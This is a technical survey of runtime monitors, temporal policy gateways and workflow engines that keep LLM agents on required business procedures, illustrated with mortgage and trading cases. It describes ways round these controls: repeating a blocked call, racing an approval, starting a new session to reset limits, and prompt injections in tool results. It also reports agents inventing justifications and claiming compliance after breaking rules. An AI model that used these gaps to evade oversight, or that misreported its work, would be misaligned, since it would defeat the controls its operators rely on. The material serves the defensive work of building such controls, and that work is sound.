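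MENTOR therefore also suggests what the agent should do next. Before deployment, it turns the manual into a game where the agent's moves are tool calls and the environment's moves are the results. At every position, software marks the calls after which compliance could no longer be guaranteed and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. Because the analysis covers every result a tool might return, it can rule out a call that looks harmless but could leave the agent with no permitted way to continue.

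In one example, a company's manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking a trip, but the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago without checking. MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule, and gives the exact call that checks the distance between the two cities. If the agent tries to end the session without booking anything, MENTOR blocks that too, unless the agent has reached a limit on the number of calls.

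Small models did not always follow this advice. For open models, MENTOR can also change the probabilities during generation, so that the model cannot name forbidden tools and is more likely to name useful ones. This raised Llama 3.1's pass rate on MANTRA tasks from roughly 5–20 percent, depending on the domain, to 30–60 percent. Stronger models usually did better with advice in plain text.

Agents remained far from reliable even with this help. MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate from 62 to 77 percent on the company-operations tasks and from 21 to 40 percent on the retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate on the retail tasks rose only from 23 to 26 percent. Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR partly on their own benchmark, but it also improved results on AgentOrca, the earlier version of SOPBench, where Qwen3's pass rate in healthcare rose from 23 to 92 percent.

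How strictly a monitor refuses calls matters as well. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested two policies on seven models. Under "block and warn", the monitor refuses a forbidden call and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. Under "soft block", the monitor ends the session once the agent has broken the same rule three times. The tasks used artificial tools with names like "tool_a" that performed simple arithmetic. The figures below are average scores for the share of rules satisfied, with important rules counting for more:

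| Model | No blocking | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |

Block and warn helped five of the seven models, most of all DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two that got slightly worse already had the highest scores without it. Soft block gave the lowest score for three models, because ending the session also ended any chance to recover. (The paper's text counts four such models, but its own figures show three.)

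Block and warn does not enforce a rule in Schneider's sense, because any agent can break the rule by repeating the blocked call. Agents rarely did so in these tests, so the warning was usually enough to redirect them. This may be an acceptable compromise for a mistake that a later step can correct, but it is not acceptable for an early loan closing.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a session partway through a transaction may also leave a system in an inconsistent state, for example with money withdrawn from one account but not yet credited to another. Their tests could not measure this risk because no action in them needed to be undone.

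### Training on the same formulas

AgentLTL's compliance score can also serve as a training reward. A finished trace that satisfies most of its rules gets a higher reward than one that satisfies few, so the model gets useful feedback before it can follow a whole procedure. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 examples built from 15 simplified procedures. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the final answer and a quarter from similarity to a correct trace.

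They then tested the model on 39 tasks based on two patterns left out of the training. The share of correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent, and the compliance score rose from 62.8 to 80.3 percent. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often cycled through its tools without making progress.

The compliance score was only part of the reward, so these gains can't all be credited to the formulas. The experiment also tested only one small model, which still got no correct answers after training on tasks that combined nested loops with branches. A model that scores 80 percent on new procedures still needs a monitor, but if it proposes fewer forbidden calls, it will get fewer refusals and have fewer chances to stall.

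### What perfect compliance covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the formulas and Agent-C allows another call, the trace with that call added also complies. Their tests showed 100 percent compliance, as the proof predicts. The guarantee covers only the rules as written and the facts available to the program.

People wrote or reviewed the rules in most of these studies. Kamath and colleagues encoded the τ-bench policies by hand. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a version for the retail domain, which achieved the same compliance and task success with Qwen3-8B but contained some unnecessary checks. Xiao and colleagues drafted their rules with a language model and had people inspect them before use. For SOPBench, they could start from the benchmark's structured list of conditions, which is much clearer than a typical office manual. A group of agents running on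 Claude Opus 5 wrote MENTOR's rules, testing and revising their own drafts. When weaker models wrote the rules, compliance was lower.

A monitor can do well in a live test and still have large gaps in its rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench traces from 23 models through the same set of rules. ContrAgent wrongly blocked fewer than 1 percent of the safe traces for 19 of the models, and at most 4.5 percent for any model. But it caught only about 75 percent of the traces in which an agent had completed a forbidden action, and 55 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Correcting the monitor's reading of the most influential fact raised the 75 percent figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the remaining misses come from conditions their rules do not cover. The 98 percent from the live test therefore does not represent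 ContrAgent's general detection rate.

ContrAgent does not check τ²-bench rules that depend on facts from the customer database, and neither ContrAgent nor MENTOR can ensure that what an agent tells a customer is correct. Watching only tool calls also lets some attacks through. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other tool results, the agent made no malicious call in 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others led it to give a harmful answer in text.

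The facts in the trace can also be wrong. Several τ-bench rules require the customer to confirm before the agent changes anything, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record the customer's agreement. Agent-C can ensure that this call comes first, but it has no independent evidence that the customer agreed. A similar problem arises with MENTOR, whose manual allows business-class flights only for urgent trips with no economy seats left. Unguarded agents sometimes invented an urgent reason. MENTOR has a separate model extract the reason from the original request, so a reason the agent invents has no effect. But that model can also make mistakes, and TRAC has a similar limitation because its proof of correctness assumes that its labeler never errs.

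Perfect compliance is also weak evidence that an agent completed every required step. Agent-C's rules can require one call to follow another. If the model tries to end the session before making the required call, Agent-C marks the session as ending in error but does not make the call itself. Its guarantee for whole sessions covers only sessions without this mark.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Two of ContrAgent's three authors, Yifeng Xiao and Johnna Liu, list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the program is based on that company's open-source monitor. One of Agent-C's six authors is affiliated with Meta, although none of the tested agents ran on a Meta model. In nearly all of these comparisons, the researchers tested their own system against other systems and chose how to configure them.

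### Order and clock time

Most of these monitors check the order of events but cannot measure the time between them:

| System | Order of steps | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | Yes | A predicate for the time since an event, outside the formal model |
| Agent-C | Yes | No operator for durations |
| AgentLTL | Yes | Outside its current set of rules |
| TRAC | Yes | No operator for durations |
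| MENTOR | Yes | No operator for durations |

AgentSpec checks conditions on the current situation at each step and has no temporal operators like those in these five systems. DynaGuard accepts any rule in English, including one about days or hours, but a language model must then reason about time.

A monitor that checks only order would stop the mortgage agent from closing before the borrower has received the Closing Disclosure, but would allow a closing one minute after the borrower receives it. ContrAgent could enforce the waiting period with its elapsed-time predicate, which reads the timestamp that the agent's software records with each event. The predicate measures ordinary time, so the lender would still have to account for Sundays and holidays.

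If a monitor has no clock, other software could work out whether a waiting period is over. Agent-C could then look up the answer in a database, as it does other facts. In TRAC, the labeler could mark the wait as over once the log contains the right date. These extensions are plausible, but none of the studies reports separate results for waiting periods, so the high compliance figures are evidence only about rules on order, conditions and amounts.

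## How does a commercial gateway enforce rules with time windows?

In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a blocking monitor that measures the time between events. It is part of Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, and works inside a gateway, a server that passes an agent's tool calls to the tools. Customers use Dogwood, Amazon's open-source rule language, to write what AWS calls temporal policies, which allow or refuse a call depending on what happened within a stated period before it. Dogwood's core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic.

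### The path of a request

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) is a blog post that outlines how the gateway handles a call. With details from the official documentation, the steps are:

1. The customer's software sends the call to the gateway with a session ID, which the software chooses.
2. The policy engine looks up the events already recorded for that session.
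3. The engine evaluates its rules against the call and those events. Each rule is either a permit or a forbid.
4. The engine allows the call if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. Otherwise it refuses the call.
5. The engine records the outcome, which can affect later decisions.

*Authoring temporal policies*, in AWS's documentation, describes three kinds of event that a call can leave in the history. The engine records a "request" when it authorises a call, a "response" when the tool returns successfully, and an "error" when it refuses the call or the tool fails. Only a response contains the tool's results.

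According to the blog, the gateway generates a session ID for any call that lacks one, but *Temporal policies*, in AWS's documentation, states that such calls fail if the engine has any temporal policies. Failing is safer because a new ID would start an empty history, so earlier transfers would not count toward a limit on repeated transfers.

### Three rules for a trade

The blog's example is an agent that manages portfolios for a private bank. Three of its rules, with the names shortened, use these conditions:

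| Rule | Condition in Dogwood | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Required earlier step | `formerly within 5m load_portfolio::response` | The agent successfully loaded the portfolio in the past five minutes |
| Fresh data | `formerly within 30s get_market_price::response` | The agent received a market price in the past 30 seconds |
| One approval per trade | `!execute_trade::response since within 24h approve_trade::response` | An adviser approved a trade in the past 24 hours, and no trade has completed since |

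The approval rule covers trades of $25,000 or more. In the blog, the five-minute condition applies to rebalancing a portfolio, but the bank also wants the agent to load the portfolio before it trades.

Suppose the agent loads the portfolio at 10:00:00, an adviser approves a trade at 10:01:00, and the agent fetches a price at 10:02:00. The agent's first $30,000 trade completes within seconds. The adviser gives a second approval at 10:03:00, and the agent fetches another price at 10:06:00. The table shows four proposed trades of $30,000 each:

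| Time of proposal | Portfolio loaded? | Price fresh? | Approval unused? | If all three are required | If each is a separate permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| 10:02:20 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse | Allow |
| 10:03:05 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| 10:06:10 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Allow |

The last column differs because one applicable permit is enough. If an author writes three requirements as three permits, the agent needs to meet only one. The author can instead join the conditions in a single permit, which uses all three temporal operators AWS allows per policy. Or the author can write one general permit for trades and a forbid for each missing requirement. Amazon takes this approach in an example that forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved that particular charge.

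Five of the blog's seven example policies are permits that cover trades. If a customer installed all of them as printed, an agent with a fresh price could make a large trade without approval. Three of the five also fail to match their descriptions:

- The policy that should tie a trade to a portfolio from the client's profile compares profile IDs instead of portfolio IDs.
- The policy that should cap the total value of trades adds up a cost field from price lookups.
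- The policy that should suspend trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser does the reverse. It permits trades *unless* the adviser was in contact within the past 15 minutes.

Customers therefore need to test even a vendor's examples on traces before using them. They can run a policy in log-only mode, where the engine records what it would have decided but blocks nothing.

The approval rule has its own weaknesses. Any completed trade uses up the approval, so a $5,000 trade that needs no approval can cause the engine to refuse the $30,000 trade that the adviser approved. The approval is also not tied to a particular trade, so the agent could get approval to buy one stock and use it to buy another. The documentation's pattern for a share sale is better because it requires the approved stock and number of shares to match the current request.

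An agent can also use one approval twice, because the approval counts as unused until the engine records the response, shortly after the call completes. If the agent proposes two large trades a second apart and the first takes three seconds, one approval covers both. Counting requests instead of responses would make every trade block itself, because the engine includes the current request in its evaluation. AWS advises customers to wait for each response before sending a call that depends on it. For large sums, it is safer for the trading system itself to mark the approval as used before it executes the trade.

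### Writing a minimum wait

The `formerly within` operator sets a maximum age for an event, so someone writing a rule with a minimum wait of one hour has to require both that the event occurred and that it did not occur within the last hour. The formula for the three-day mortgage wait combines two conditions in the same way.

Suppose a bank gives customers an hour to object before its agent releases a payment. The bank can write one permit and one forbid, both restricted to events about the same payment:

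- Permit `release_payment` when `formerly within 24h notify_customer::response`
- Forbid `release_payment` when `formerly within 1h notify_customer::response`

The permit rule follows the pattern in AWS's authoring guide for requiring an earlier step, and the forbid rule follows the guide's pattern for a cool-down. The cool-down stops an agent from repeating a transfer within a minute of the last one.

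If the agent notifies the customer at 9:00 and sends a corrected notice at 11:00, the two rules produce these decisions:

| Release proposed at | Notice in past 24 hours? | Notice in past hour? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:55 | No | No | Refuse |
| 9:30 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 10:30 | Yes | No | Allow |
| 11:20 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 12:10 | Yes | No | Allow |
| 11:30 the next day | No | No | Refuse |

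The corrected notice restarts the wait, as the bank would want. The permission also expires 24 hours after the last notice, because the engine cannot check events older than that.

The permit's condition also guards against a change of session. If the permit covered all payments and the software started a new session after a notice, the agent could release a payment immediately, because the new history would contain no notice. With both conditions, the gateway refuses the payment when the history is empty.

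The delay in recording responses affects this rule too. For a moment after the corrected notice goes out at 11:00, the history contains only the response from 9:00, so the engine would allow a release. The bank can prevent this with a second forbid that matches notice *requests* from the past hour, since the engine records those when it authorises the call. Notifying and paying are separate actions, so here a request does not block itself.

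### Three transfers at once

The choice between requests and responses also determines whether a spending cap works, because agents can send several calls without waiting for the results. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 cap proposes three $2,000 transfers before any of them has completed.

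| Transfer | Total of completed responses | Decision | Total of requests, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The rule that adds up responses lets $6,000 through, but changing one word so that it adds up requests makes it stop at $4,000.

A rule that adds up responses can fail even when the agent sends the transfers one at a time. When the agent proposes the third transfer, the completed ones total $4,000, which is below the cap. Adding the current transfer's amount to that total would fix the rule for sequential transfers, but simultaneous ones would still get through.

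The drawback of counting requests is that an authorised transfer still uses up part of the cap if it later fails at the bank. An agent whose first two transfers failed would have moved no money but still could not make a third. For a spending cap, overcounting is usually better than undercounting, and Amazon also calls it the safer reading.

Amazon's pages are inconsistent about whether a refused transfer also counts. In its post on writing policies, Amazon counts refused attempts towards a limit on requests, but according to the documentation, the engine records a refused call as an error, not a request. Suppose the third transfer, of $2,000, is refused and the agent then tries to send $1,000. By the documentation, the total is exactly $5,000 and the transfer goes through. If the refused $2,000 also counted, the engine would refuse the new transfer because the total would be $7,000. Customers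 who need a strict cap should test this case.

### The limits of a session's history

AWS documents several limits on temporal policies:

| Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No condition can look back more than 24 hours | The engine cannot measure a wait of several days directly |
| An engine can have 25 temporal policies | If each waiting period takes two policies, there is room for 12 |
| A policy can have three temporal operators | Authors have to split longer rules into several policies |
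| History covers one session | Starting a new session resets every count and total |
| Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the engine's active sessions | Earlier approvals and lookups no longer count, and the agent has to repeat them |

The blog's pricing note mentions 100 temporal policies per engine, but the documented quota is 25. The documentation warns that a limit on calls per session is not a security control against a caller who can choose a new session ID.

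AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation, but a customer can keep one session per user to enforce a daily budget. A session expires after 24 hours without activity. The gateway also ties each session to the caller's identity, so two people who send the same session ID get separate histories. If the gateway is unauthenticated, everyone who uses the same ID shares one history.

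Because of these limits, the gateway cannot directly enforce the three-business-day mortgage wait. If the borrower receives the Closing Disclosure on Monday morning, that event is outside the longest possible window by Tuesday afternoon, but the loan cannot close before Thursday. If the borrower acknowledges the document through the lender's website, the agent's session history won't include that event at all unless the agent looks it up.

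An author could try to build the wait from a chain of shorter ones. The agent would call a marker tool at least 18 hours after the disclosure, then a second marker and a third, each at least 18 hours after the one before. It could close the loan at least 18 hours after the third marker, for a total wait of at least 72 hours. But each call would have to come less than 24 hours after the one before, so one missed marker would break the chain. Any change to the engine's temporal policies would also break it. The chain would not account for Sundays and holidays, and it would have to restart after a corrected disclosure.

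Tracking the three-day wait in the lender's loan system is simpler, since that system keeps its record of disclosures and corrections for as long as the loan lasts. The lender can calculate the earliest closing date there and give the agent a lookup tool that reports whether that date has arrived. The gateway can then use a Dogwood rule to block the closing unless the tool returned "yes" for the same loan within the past minute. A correction could still arrive within that minute, so the closing tool should check the date again.

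Dogwood can also read the current time directly. For example, a bank can restrict refunds to between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC. AWS treats such conditions as separate from temporal policies because they don't use the session's history.

The gateway still cannot enforce deadlines. According to InfoQ, AWS's roadmap includes time windows tied to the clock, such as a calendar day, and statements about what must eventually happen. Such statements would let a policy author express the duty to send a Loan Estimate. But AWS describes temporal policies as controls that allow or deny requests and do not call tools, so the gateway still could not send the estimate itself.

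### Checking the rules before use

Dogwood extends Cedar, an older AWS language for access rules, and accepts every Cedar policy unchanged. A Cedar decision depends only on the current request, not on earlier events, so a solver can examine all possible requests at once. For instance, it could check whether any combination of rules allows a junior adviser to make a trade above $25,000, without anyone testing each amount.

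Cedar's analysis tools cannot analyse a set of policies that contains temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the history and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field of the request. Cedar alone would treat these fields as independent, even though a price that arrived in the past 30 seconds, for example, also arrived in the past five minutes.

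This loss matters because a solver easily finds mistakes such as writing separate permits for joint requirements. The engine also has to store events, and evaluation may take longer as the history grows. The gateway reports the time it spends on temporal policies for each request, so customers can measure the delay on their own traffic.

AWS has since restored some advance checking with Greenlight, a service it released in preview in December 2026. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and a solver checks them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports that Greenlight flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. Customers can then deploy the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company and early user, wants to check its agents against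 the thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that Greenlight's rules can depend on earlier events in a task, and that its solver searches every order of tool calls for a path that breaks a rule. He also notes that some checks are inconclusive, and that the solver can prove the rules consistent but not correct. He describes checks on the order of calls, which doesn't establish that the solver can also reason about a 30-second window or an hour's wait.

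Dogwood can now be used outside the gateway. AWS released the language with a reference interpreter meant for testing, not production. It later announced the Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that uses Dogwood to restrict agents.

NVIDIA is moving in the same direction with OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, but its support for rules about time is less developed. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that the project is adopting Cedar partly because a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare. Raman includes temporal policies only as a preview of later work.

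## What changes when a workflow engine decides the order of steps?

A workflow engine decides which step may run next and stores the state of each mortgage application for the weeks it takes to process. It can also start the agent, or another program, on a set date. Amazon's gateway cannot look back more than 24 hours, and it never starts an agent that has stopped.

Companies used workflow engines for insurance claims and loan applications long before language models. For every case in progress, the engine stores the current step, the data collected so far, the running timers and the messages it is waiting for. When a step finishes, a message arrives or a timer expires, the engine checks the process definition and starts whatever comes next. No model has to run between these events, so thousands of loan applications can stay pending while using little computing power.

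### Three ways to divide the work

In the strictest arrangement, the engine fixes the order of steps and the model decides only how to do the work within a step. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes this for BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard for drawing procedures as diagrams that software can run. A step can be an "agentic task" with its own prompt, model and tools. The agent reads its inputs from the stored state of the process and writes its outputs back to it. The diagram determines when the task runs and what follows from the result.

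A looser engine lets the model choose among the currently permitted steps. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attaches a list of preconditions to each tool. Its hospital-booking agent must check the hospital, then the department, before it looks for free appointments. It can still answer questions, or go back a step if the patient changes hospitals.

In the loosest arrangement, the model chooses its own steps and calls fixed workflows as tools. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared collection of tested workflows for personal assistants, but reports no measurements. An assistant asked to book a place that a friend recommended by email would select a booking workflow instead of improvising a series of calls. The booking workflow could not delete files, whatever the email contained. But the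 model would still decide whether to call a workflow and in what order to call several, so a lender's closing workflow would have to check the disclosure dates itself.

The table shows one mortgage in June 2026 under the two arrangements in which the engine controls the order. The borrower acknowledges each document on the day it is sent.

| Event | Engine fixes the order | Model chooses among permitted steps |
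|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 1: application arrives | Engine starts a deadline timer and has the model draft the Loan Estimate | Engine starts the same timer; model may draft the estimate or first ask the borrower a question |
| June 2: loan officer approves the draft | Engine sends the estimate and calculates June 10 as the earliest closing date | Engine permits sending; model sends the estimate; engine calculates the same date |
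| June 3: borrower indicates an intent to proceed | Engine charges the appraisal fee and orders the appraisal | Engine permits the fee; model decides when to charge it |
| June 8: borrower receives the Closing Disclosure | Engine sets a timer for June 11 | Engine sets the same timer and does not permit closing |
| June 9: lender adds a prepayment penalty; borrower receives a corrected disclosure | Engine replaces the timer with one for June 12 | Engine does the same |
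| June 12: timer expires | Engine starts the closing | Engine permits closing and starts the model, which has to choose it |

If the workflow engine decides the order of steps, the model has no tool for closing the loan, so it cannot close it early. If the model decides the order, it can postpone the appraisal at the borrower's request, even if nobody planned for that in advance. However, if the model never sent the estimate, the loan would stall, and only the deadline timer would reveal this in time.

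### How a process survives a crash

Over several weeks, servers restart and programs crash. Durable execution lets a program continue after a crash from the point it had reached. Temporal, an engine that offers this, separates workflows from activities. A workflow is code that determines the order of steps, and activities do the work, such as sending an email. Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, can run its agents on Temporal. According to Pydantic's documentation, requests to the model must then run as activities, and so must tool calls that may involve input or output.

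Temporal records the scheduling and the result of each activity in an event history, as AI Engineer explains in its summary of a 2025 conference talk. Suppose the history of a loan contains these entries when the worker (the process that runs the code) crashes:

1. The application arrived.
2. The engine scheduled a draft of the Loan Estimate.
3. The model returned a draft with closing costs of $6,240.
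4. The loan officer approved the draft.
5. The engine scheduled the sending of the estimate.

A second worker takes over and runs the workflow code again from the beginning, using the history to fill in what has already happened. This is called replay:

1. The code requests a draft. The history contains one, so the code gets the $6,240 draft back without a new call to the model.
2. The code requests approval. The history contains that too, so the loan officer does not have to approve the draft again.
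3. The code requests the sending of the estimate. The history contains no result for this activity, so the engine has to run it again.

Recording the model's output is essential because the model might answer differently the second time. A new draft might list costs of $6,310, and the recorded approval would then apply to a draft the loan officer never saw. If the model first judged an application complete but judged it incomplete during replay, the code would request more documents, and the rest of the history would no longer match. For the same reason, workflow code should reuse recorded times and random numbers during replay instead of generating new ones. Programmers who change the code while loans are in progress must also make sure that the new code fits the old histories.

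Because the worker crashed before reporting a result, replay cannot show whether it had already sent the estimate. The borrower may get two copies if the engine repeats the step, or none if it does not. A second copy does little harm, unlike charging an appraisal fee twice.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time the engine repeats a step. For the appraisal fee, it could combine the loan number and the name of the fee. The payment system stores the key with the first charge, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again. The workflow code should create the key, because a model might write a new one on each attempt. If an outside system does not support such keys, the workflow has to check whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying.

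Microsoft's Agent Framework can save checkpoints, snapshots of a workflow's state. According to Microsoft's documentation, a developer can resume from a chosen checkpoint, even in a new instance of the workflow. The components that carry out the steps must save their own state, or the checkpoint will not include it. Resuming from an early checkpoint repeats the steps that followed it, so these steps also need protection against taking effect twice.

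Durable execution does not by itself enforce a procedure. If the workflow is just the agent's ordinary loop, the engine will accurately restore a session in which the agent skipped a required disclosure. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, similarly note that LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, saves an agent's state but does not by itself define when a step is blocked, cancelled or finished.

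### How to build each rule

| Rule | In a workflow engine | For an agent that has only instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The only path to the closing passes through the disclosure | The agent has to check before it closes |
| Waiting period | A durable timer sits between the disclosure and the closing | The agent has to come back on the right day |
| Deadline | A timer runs alongside the work and starts an alert or a fallback | The agent has to finish in time, and nothing happens if it does not |
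| Approval | The process stays suspended until an answer arrives | The agent has to refrain from going on without an answer |

A workflow engine enforces step order by permitting only certain transitions from one step to the next. Each transition is only as reliable as the evidence that triggers it. *StateGate* (2026) criticises orchestration frameworks for relying on the agent's own report that a stage is complete. This is a weakness because agents in *Unfinished-Bench* often reported compliance after breaking a rule. A lender can avoid it by letting the process leave the "send disclosure" step only when the mail system confirms that the disclosure was sent.

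**Waiting period.** A durable timer keeps the time when the process should continue in the engine's storage, so a crash does not erase it. When the borrower receives the Closing Disclosure, a date function calculates the earliest closing date and the engine sets the timer. If a correction restarts the wait, the engine cancels the timer and sets a new one. If the engine is down when a timer expires, the process continues after the engine restarts. This delay is harmless for a waiting period but can cause a missed deadline, so deadline timers should expire well before the legal limit.

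**Deadline.** The timer for a deadline runs in parallel with the work. For an application that arrives on June 1, when the estimate is due by the end of June 4, the process could look like this:

1. The engine has the model draft the estimate and sets a timer for 1 p.m. on June 4.
2. If the estimate goes out, the borrower withdraws or the lender declines the application, the engine cancels the timer.
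3. If the timer expires first, the engine alerts a loan officer and sets a second timer for 4:50 p.m.
4. If the second timer also expires, the engine sends an estimate calculated by a simpler system.

This means the engine enforces the deadline without waiting for the model. If the model is still working on its draft at 4:50 p.m., the engine has to discard any draft that arrives later, or the borrower could receive two different estimates.

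In Microsoft's framework, a component can send a request to a person and wait for the response before the workflow continues, according to Microsoft's page on human involvement. A Microsoft blog post combines this with checkpoints, so that the workflow can pause for approval and later resume from the last checkpoint. *Building Human-in-the-loop AI Workflows with Microsoft Agent Framework* (Manchikanti, 2025) applies the approach to fraud detection, with autonomous agents inside a fixed process. Temporal's *Durable AI* also offers ready-made examples with a human in the loop. An approval step needs its own timer, because an unanswered request would otherwise suspend the loan indefinitely. The engine can ensure that an answer arrives, but not that the person considers the request carefully.

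An operator could instead tell the agent to wait three days and try again. If the session ends, nothing restarts the agent on the third day. If the session stays open and the agent checks the date every hour, the wait takes 72 rounds of the loop, and the agent might decide to close the loan early in any of them. Agents in PM-Bench also often missed pending tasks or acted at the wrong time. A sensible compromise is to give the agent a tool for requesting a timer from the engine, but a binding wait should start automatically when the borrower receives the disclosure, because the agent may forget to use the tool.

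### Comparisons with free agents

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model should not control loops and branches at all. Its example is an agent that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A three-line loop in ordinary code goes through all eight, whereas a model that keeps count itself may skip one. Experiments generally support letting software control the order, with important exceptions. The comparisons below are evidence only about order and branching, because none of them measures waiting periods or legal deadlines.

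An early test, *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), divided the job of answering questions from a database into separate states for listing the tables, inspecting them, writing a query, verifying the result and handling errors. The model received a short prompt for each state. The comparison agent used ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls under one long prompt.

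With GPT-3.5, StateFlow succeeded on 63.7 percent of tasks and ReAct on 50.7 percent. StateFlow cost about a fifth as much, mainly because its prompts were shorter. Rewriting ReAct's examples to follow the same sequence achieved about half of the gain, raising its success rate to 57.7 percent. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did not help, and StateFlow still led by 69.3 to 60.2 percent.

#### When a tool fails

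Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested business procedures, including one for loan applications, in 703 simulated conversations. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. For the other, software showed only the current step and its tools, and ordinary code chose the next step from the tools' results. A conversation scored zero if any call was missing, superfluous or out of order, and otherwise received the share of correct values in its calls. These are the average scores with GPT-4o:

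| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer does not supply some information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The engine made no difference when everything went well. When something went wrong, the agent given the whole procedure often carried on, while the agent using the engine stopped. The smaller GPT-4o-mini with the engine scored 0.649 overall, higher than GPT-4o without it (0.564). These models are old, and the researchers' company, Observe.AI, uses this design in its own products.

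#### Showing, telling and blocking

Zhang and colleagues separated several things an engine can do with its stored state. Their agents managed a 10-step purchasing project. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again. An agent succeeded only if it carried out every required step exactly the required number of times and did nothing else.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
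|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and the conversation | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for each request | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| An instruction, plus blocking of forbidden steps | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In one conversation, the checklist marked a step as done, and the agent mentioned this in its reply but then repeated the step. An accurate record of progress is therefore not enough to stop models like these from repeating steps. The advantage of blocking over instructions is less certain, because the scoring counted refusals that cited the step's code as actions. Under more lenient scoring, the difference was not significant for Qwen3-235B.

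A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 conversations without stored state when its instructions included the rule that each step happens only once.

Blocking also depends on the software tracking the state correctly. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the users' requests, the software assigned about 2 percent of them to the wrong step, and success with blocking fell from 100 to 78 percent. One such mistake in a long conversation can cause a missed step. In the main tests, most of the remaining failures were steps the agent did not take, and blocking cannot force an agent to take a step.

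#### Where order matters most

In Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, a second model tracks the agent's position in a graph of the procedure and tells the agent which step is missing. Ordinary code stores the position between turns. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and a task from τ²-bench counted only if the agent passed it on all four attempts:

| Set-up | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 25% | 57.5% |
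| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 32.5% | 35% |
| Second model with the policy text | 35% | 57.5% |
| Second model with the graph and the stored position | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt helped little in telecom and made results worse in retail, though each column covers only 40 tasks. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the complete system scored 61.4 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for the free agent. On the full telecom set, it raised the score from 19.3 to 61.4 percent. The larger gain in telecom is consistent with the policies, since 54 percent of telecom requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5 percent in retail.

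PolicyGuide is weaker than a true workflow engine. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each user message, but an agent can get the change through by immediately repeating the call.

#### Counter-evidence

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either the whole procedure in its prompt or one step at a time through LangGraph, with 200 conversations for each set-up and domain. A language model graded the results.

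| Domain | Steps | Failures, whole procedure in the prompt | Failures, one step at a time | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 against $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 against $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% | $0.223 against $0.174 |

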